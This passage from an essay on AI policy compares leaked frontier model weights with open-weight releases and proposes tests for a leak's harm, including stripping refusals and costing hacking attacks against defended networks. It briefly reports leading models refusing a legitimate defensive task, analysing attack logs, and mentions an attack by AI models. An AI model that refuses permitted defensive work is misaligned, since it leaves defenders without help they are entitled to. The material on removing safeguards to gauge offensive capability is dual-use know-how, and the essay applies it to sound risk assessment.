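Open weights give users privacy and control, and they make some kinds of safety research possible, including some of AISI's own. In July, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies asked the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to a report quoted on DSHR's Blog.

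Open weights can also help defenders. According to another report quoted there, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to examine the logs after an attack by OpenAI's models, because safeguards meant to stop attackers had made other leading models refuse to help.

An illicit copy would bring some of these benefits, but mostly to people who don't mind the legal risk.

| Use | With an open-weight model | With a leaked or stolen one |
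|---|---|---|
| Private use at home | Yes | Yes, if the person can get and run a copy |
| Defending a company's network | Yes | Possible, but the company could face a lawsuit |
| Safety research | Yes | Some, though universities may forbid it |
| Starting a competing business | Yes, if the licence allows it | Difficult to do openly |
| Crime, spying and weapons work | Yes | Yes |

The LLaMA leak brought some benefits, since hobbyists learned to run and improve language models at home. But a hospital or bank that wants to protect its network is much less likely than a criminal to use stolen weights. A leak therefore tends to favor attackers over defenders more than an open release of the same model would. If the thief keeps the weights secret, the public gets no benefit.

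An open-weight developer can also prepare a model for release. Maier reports that Moonshot measured and reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the model. Someone might be able to restore that ability with further training, and AISI says the model never refused its hacking tests. Still, a thief would get a closed model with its abilities intact, and defenders would get no warning.

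A leak could also discourage investment. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, argues that free models already do this because they make it harder for developers to earn back what they spend. A leak would affect the developer more directly, because it would be competing with a free copy of its own model. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome a drop in investment, but the developer's customers could get fewer new models.

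### How to tell whether a leak matters

Testers should first measure how much better the leaked model is than the best open-weight model available on the day of the leak. They should remove the refusals from both and compare them on the abilities that worry people most. AISI already does much of this for hacking. A model could be ordinary at hacking and still be unusually good at biology or AI research, so each area needs its own test.

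The harm also depends on how often the model succeeds against real defences. None of AISI's ranges has staff who watch for intruders and respond, and AISI warns that success on them doesn't prove a model could break into a well-defended network. Testers could add such a team and record the cost of each success. Without one, Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each. If each success against an active team cost $50, almost any criminal could afford to attack thousands of companies, but few would bother at $500,000.

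Governments also need to know how quickly organisations install fixes, especially hospitals, power companies and others that many people depend on. If most of them take a year, a six-month delay won't help them much. To measure the effect on AI research, a developer could give similar projects to teams with and without the model and compare how long they take. This would show how much a rival with enough accelerators might gain from stealing it.

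Kimi K3.1 Pro may provide the most direct evidence. Its weights have been public since November 2026, and anyone can use them without being monitored. Investigators can look for signs that attackers used the model, and compare the number and success rate of attacks with earlier months. Some increase would probably have happened anyway, as other models improved. But if Kimi K3.1 Pro plays little part in serious attacks, a leak of Mythos Preview in April might have done less harm than its test scores suggest.
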